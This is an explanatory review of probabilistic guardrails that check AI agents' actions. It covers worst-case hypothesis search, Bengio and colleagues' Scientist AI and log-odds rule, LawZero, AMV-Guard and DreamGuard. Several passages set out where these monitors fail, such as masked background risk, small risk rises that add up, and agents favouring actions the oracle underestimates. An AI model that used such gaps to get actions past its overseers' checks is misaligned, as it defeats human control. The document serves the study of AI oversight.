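The search for the worst case resembles MAP, the problem of finding the most probable values of some variables when the others are unknown. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, show that MAP is even harder than calculating probabilities. It remains NP-complete in loop-free networks, where probabilities are easy to compute, and even there no algorithm can approximate it effectively. Their approximate methods were often accurate in experiments, but without a useful guarantee.

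These are worst-case results, and a designer might choose a class of hypotheses that avoids them. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) mentions one exception, an efficient randomized algorithm for networks whose conditional probabilities are never extreme. But a guardrail is mainly for preventing rare disasters, whose probabilities are extreme by definition.

### What a certificate would have to prove

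Certifying a deployed guardrail would require proving limits on all three errors from the reactor example at once. First, except with probability δ₁, the computed weight of the true hypothesis must be at least 1/*k* of its exact weight throughout the deployment. Second, for every proposed action, the estimated harm probability under the true hypothesis must be at least 1/*r* of the correct one. Third, except with probability δ₂, every search must return a plausible hypothesis whose estimated harm probability is at least as high as that of the true hypothesis.

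A guardrail with a cut-off of α/*k* and a rejection threshold of C/*r* would then never accept an action with a true harm probability above C, except with probability at most δ + δ₁ + δ₂. Over T accepted actions,

$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ accepted actions}) \;\le\; \delta + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + T\,C$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, δ = 0.05 and C = 0.00001, the limit on the total risk rises from 6 to 8 per cent if δ₁ and δ₂ are each 0.01. With *k* = 10 and *r* = 2, the guardrail would also need a cut-off one-tenth as high and a threshold half as high.

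These conditions concern the true hypothesis, which nobody can identify. In practice, they would have to hold for every hypothesis that might be true and every sequence of data the agent might produce. Good average accuracy on typical actions isn't enough, because an agent may come to favour actions whose risk the oracle underestimates. Bengio and colleagues add that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors.

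The condition in Lei and colleagues' theorem is the closest to what is needed, because a limit on the loss along every path gives *k* directly. But the limit has to hold even on paths to hypotheses the network has never produced, and they describe checking this condition as intractable.

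## System designs: what guardrails built on this idea compute

Most later guardrail designs train a model to estimate the probability of harm instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. They then compare that estimate, or how much the action would raise it, with a threshold.

### Several readings of one policy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Neither part pursues goals, and one intended use of the system is to check the actions of AI agents that do.

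The guardrail starts from a safety policy written in ordinary language. The Scientist AI generates plausible readings of the policy and estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

Suppose the policy is "release no dangerous fumes" and an agent proposes to open a vent. Under one reading, with weight 0.7, fumes are dangerous only if they injure someone, which has a probability of 0.001. Under the other, with weight 0.3, any fumes that drift past the fence are dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2. If injuries can happen only beyond the fence, the probability of violating at least one reading is 0.2, while the average over the two readings is about 0.06. With the threshold C at 0.1, the guardrail rejects the action, but a guardrail that used the average would allow it.

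The probability of violating at least one reading of the policy can't be lower than the probability of violating any particular reading. This guardrail is therefore at least as cautious as a worst-case rule over the same readings when the policy's meaning is uncertain. It is less cautious than a worst-case rule when the facts are uncertain, because the inference machine averages over theories by posterior weight. Like the posterior-average rule, it would let the agent heat the reactor.

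The 2025 plan contains no equations, and some passages suggest a stricter rule. In one, the guardrail raises a warning if harm is plausible under "any reasonable interpretation" of the safety goals. Bengio and colleagues also describe their short-term guardrail as estimating probabilistic bounds over worst-case scenarios. But the plan has no equivalent of α to exclude far-fetched readings, such as counting steam from a kettle as "dangerous fumes".

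The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate risk. The long-term plan is to train the Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up human-like goals.

The design also includes a check against loopholes. If a question assumes something that has zero probability, the conditional probability is undefined, so the training objective would accept any answer. Numerical errors could have a similar effect when the premise is extremely improbable, so the guardrail should reject both kinds of question.

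### A predictor that answers questions about harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns much of this plan into definitions and theorems. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor, Q, that estimates the probability that one statement is true given another. Q's target is the exact posterior over causal models of the world.

Most training text records what people have said, which may be false, so the design labels it as a record of claims. In one example from the paper, the training data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That record is true even though the claim is false, and the predictor has to estimate the probability of the claim separately. A guardrail needs the probability that an action will injure someone, which may differ from the probability that a person would write "yes" when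 asked whether it will.

The designer states the harm event H in the same language. The predictor must give the intended reading of H some probability unless the data rule it out, a property Bengio and colleagues call semantic coverage. A dangerous reading then raises the estimated harm, but only in proportion to its probability. For the vent, the estimate would be about 0.06.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how to choose H. They say that a definition of H able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They don't need a definition that strong, because their training process never rewards the predictor for avoiding H. The definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

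### The log-odds rule

The 2026 guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities of H, one if the system releases an output and one if it abstains. It converts each to log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and calculates the rise:

$$\text{rise} = \max\big\{0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain})\big\}$$

If the rise is at least a set amount, the guardrail withholds the output. The paper calls this amount α, but here it is τ because α already stands for the plausibility cut-off.

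For both probabilities, the predictor must treat the release of an output as an intervention, estimating what it would cause without using it as evidence about the past. Similarly, a ringing fire alarm is evidence of a fire, but not to someone who set it off as a test.

Each of the two probabilities in the rule is a single estimate of an average over all the causal models, not a maximum over hypotheses. The rule can still respond strongly to an unlikely hypothesis.

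Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.999 and gives an action a one-in-a-million probability of harm, while another has weight 0.001 and gives it a probability of 0.9. Both give abstaining a one-in-a-million probability of harm. The action's average harm probability is about 0.0009, so the posterior-average rule accepts it at C = 0.01. The worst case is 0.9, so the worst-case rule rejects it if α is no more than 0.001. Compared with abstaining, the action multiplies the odds of harm by about 900. This raises the log-odds by about 6.8, so the log-odds guardrail withholds the action for any τ up to 6.8.

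With a small τ, the log-odds rule can be even more cautious than the worst-case rule. If τ is 1, a hypothesis that predicts harm with probability 0.9 needs a weight of only about two in a million to block the action.

That sensitivity depends on ε, the small number to which Bengio and colleagues raise any lower probability to avoid infinite log-odds. They don't specify its value. If ε is 0.000001 or less, the rise stays at 6.8. It falls to 4.5 when ε is 0.00001 and to 2.2 when ε is 0.0001. If ε is 0.001, both probabilities become 0.001 and the warning disappears.

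The table compares the three rules on this case and three others, with C = 0.01, α = 0.0005, τ = 1 and a negligible ε. In each case, one hypothesis has weight 0.999 and the other 0.001.

| Case | Harm probability if the system abstains | Posterior average if it acts | Worst case if it acts | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely disaster | 0.000001 | 0.0009 (accept) | 0.9 (reject) | 6.8 (reject) |
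| Same disaster with more background risk | 0.005 | 0.0059 (accept) | 0.9 (reject) | 0.17 (accept) |
| Tiny risk on which the hypotheses agree | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 (accept) | 0.000001 (accept) | 6.9 (reject) |
| Relief valve | 0.3 | 0.001 (accept) | 0.02 (reject) | 0 (accept) |

The second case is the most worrying for the log-odds rule because a background risk of 0.005 masks a suspicion about the action that is exactly as strong as in the first case. In the third case, the rule blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm because abstaining is even safer.

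The log-odds rule has an advantage in the relief valve example because it lets the agent open the valve. However, Bengio and colleagues designed the rule for situations where withholding the output is the cautious option, and they say the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries risk. If the output is an agent's action, the system also needs a safe default.

A guardrail could still use this predictor for a partial worst-case search. It could query the predictor for the probability that the coolant line is blocked, and then for the probability of harm if it is. This would also give a posterior weight to a cautious "story" that doesn't describe the rest of the world. But the second probability would be an average over all the ways the line can be blocked, so it could understate the danger of some of them. The paper doesn't propose such a search.

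### Convergence and epistemic caution

The log-odds rule also requires Q to be close to the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of questions in use on which Q is wrong by more than some margin tends to zero, while the margin also shrinks to zero.

This implies a property called epistemic caution. For a small number ρ, Q fails on a question if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. If ρ is 0.01, for example, Q fails when its probability of harm is below 0.005 but the exact posterior probability is above 0.01. Every failure is an error of more than ρ/2, so the share of failures must also tend to zero.

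This limits how *often* Q is overconfident, and the paper acknowledges that rare overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. Small absolute errors matter, as they do for the worst-case rule. If Q assigned the unlikely disaster a probability of 0.000002 instead of 0.0009, the error would be less than 0.001, but the rise would drop from 6.8 to 0.7 and the guardrail would accept the action.

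### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

Convergence implies little about a predictor taken from the middle of training. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that such a predictor is dangerous. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, instead of a system that always abstains, raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit the designer sets. The exact posterior gives the probability of H in both cases.

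Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let G be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every training step,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; G \times R$$

The proof is short. The share of dangerous predictors in each band starts at no more than R, and training multiplies it by at most G, so it ends at no more than G × R. The average over the bands can't exceed that limit, so neither can the overall chance of a dangerous predictor. If R is one in a billion and G is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. It is harder to show that R and G are small.

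The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If a predictor had a 1 per cent chance of making each of the 10,000 errors needed, and the errors were independent, it would make them all with probability 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, since their theorem doesn't assume independence.

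The assumption that these errors are independent is doubtful, because a predictor that wrongly rates gradual flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred made this mistake, the relevant probability would be 1 per cent.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose the errors of predictors in one band point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for harm. On average, those 100 dimensions account for 1 per cent of the total squared error. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 10 per cent or more is below 10⁻³¹³. But the paper acknowledges that this estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. Errors about rare disasters might well lie in such directions, which may be why the paper also requires a minimum share of training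 questions to be about harm.

The argument for a small G is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the released forecast sets the probability of moving up, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast within those limits makes itself correct, so accuracy alone would not stop the predictor from steering the number. Consequence-invariance requires any push at one position to be matched by an equal and opposite push at its mirror image. The predictor then can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, though it could still steer it towards 0.

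They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly violate it, and they admit that it is hard to test from outside. The symmetry removes one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but G could still be large if danger happens to correlate with something that training rewards.

The theorem's argument also covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. In the reactor example, one false estimate is enough to cause the accident, so it doesn't require a long chain of errors that would make it rare. The 2024 worst-case bound does cover single actions, provided that its assumptions hold.

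### Harm according to the posterior

Even a perfect copy of the exact posterior might not be safe to use. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate condition: with the guardrail applied, the exact posterior must keep the rise in log-odds over a whole deployment below the designer's limit. They state that the rule for single outputs doesn't guarantee this.

Small rises in risk can add up across outputs. At τ = 0.1, the guardrail would release 100 outputs that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the rises add together, they total nearly 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and takes a harm probability of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Part of the problem is that harm caused by earlier outputs can become part of the background for the next comparison. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the outputs, but leaves the details to future work.

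The posterior can also be wrong about the world. The 2024 theorems limit the probability of harm under the *true* hypothesis, whereas the 2026 theorem uses the exact posterior to measure how much harm a predictor causes. In the unlikely disaster example, the theorem therefore uses a harm probability of 0.0009, even if the hypothesis that gives harm a probability of 0.9 is true. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

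They also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions crafted to fool the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. Agents built around the predictor would need their own safety case. Neither R nor G can be calculated in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. This might refute a claim that R is small, but it could not confirm it.

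### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which in November 2026 still described the honest guardrail as under construction.

When LawZero released *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it presented guardrails for frontier AI systems as an ideal use of the Scientist AI. But the paper describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and it mentions experiments the team proposes but reports no results from them.

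Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. It had not decided on a final product, but its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Its vice-president of operations hoped to work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

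In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no guardrail prototype or results from testing one. No developer, including LawZero, appears to have announced a deployed system that uses the worst-case rule.

### Agent guardrails published in 2026

Other researchers have built guardrails for agents that use software tools. These guardrails measure risk more simply than the worst-case rule does, and the evidence for them comes from benchmarks instead of theorems.

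*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMV-Guard, which checks whether an agent is relying on out-of-date information. For example, an agent might be about to ship a parcel to an address it stored 60 days ago. It should confirm the address first if the item is valuable, but for printed documents a mistake may be less trouble than checking.

The system estimates the probability that each relevant memory is wrong. It lets the agent act only if the expected loss is below one limit and the probability of a large loss is below another. It computes both the expected loss and the probability of a large loss as posterior averages. Unlike the other guardrails discussed so far, it can also run a check before it decides.

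Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.28, refusing to ship costs 5 units, and a check that is right 95 per cent of the time costs 1. To minimise expected cost, the agent should ship immediately if a mistake would cost less than about 9 units, check first if it would cost between 9 and 178, and refuse without checking if it would cost more. Above 178, checking first is worse than refusing because an address that passes the check still has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong.

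Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, and repeated the test three times with different random observations.

| Policy | Harmful gate decisions | Raw harm | Cases in which the agent proceeds | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 68.75% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 28.02% | 62.67% | 1.976 |
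| Fixed version of the same gate | 0% | 6.82% | 38.83% | 1.843 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.03% | 44.17% | 1.219 |

Choosing checks one at a time cut their cost by a third compared with the fixed version and let the agent proceed more often, with almost the same raw harm. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, a reduced version of the method cut the cost of checks by 21.3 per cent, but it allowed slightly fewer safe actions, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

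The worst-case rule could also use such checks to reduce over-caution. In the reactor example, suppose a flow meter gives a reading that is ten times as probable if the coolant line is clear as if it is blocked. That reading would cut the weight of the blocked-line hypothesis from 0.02 to about 0.002, below a cut-off of 0.004, without anyone heating the reactor. But a check can't rule out a false hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one until the agent acts.

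*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that develops over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard keeps a compact summary of what the agent has done, predicts how the proposed action would change it, and computes one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up.

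DreamGuard then combines the immediate score with two running averages of the other score, using a formula that treats them roughly like independent warnings. If the three numbers were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 with full weight, the combined score would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.58, higher than any of them. It blocks an action if the immediate score reaches one threshold, and holds it if the combined score reaches another. The scores come from one trained model, so a plausible hypothesis that the model hasn't learned can't raise them.

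Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using runs known to be safe. This helps control how often the guardrail interrupts harmless work, a rate the worst-case theorems do not bound. Unlike those theorems, this calibration does not bound the probability of missed harm. In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe long runs and took an average of 25 milliseconds per check. In a separate online evaluation, it reached a safety rate of 72.92 per cent while preserving 90.38 per cent of task utility.
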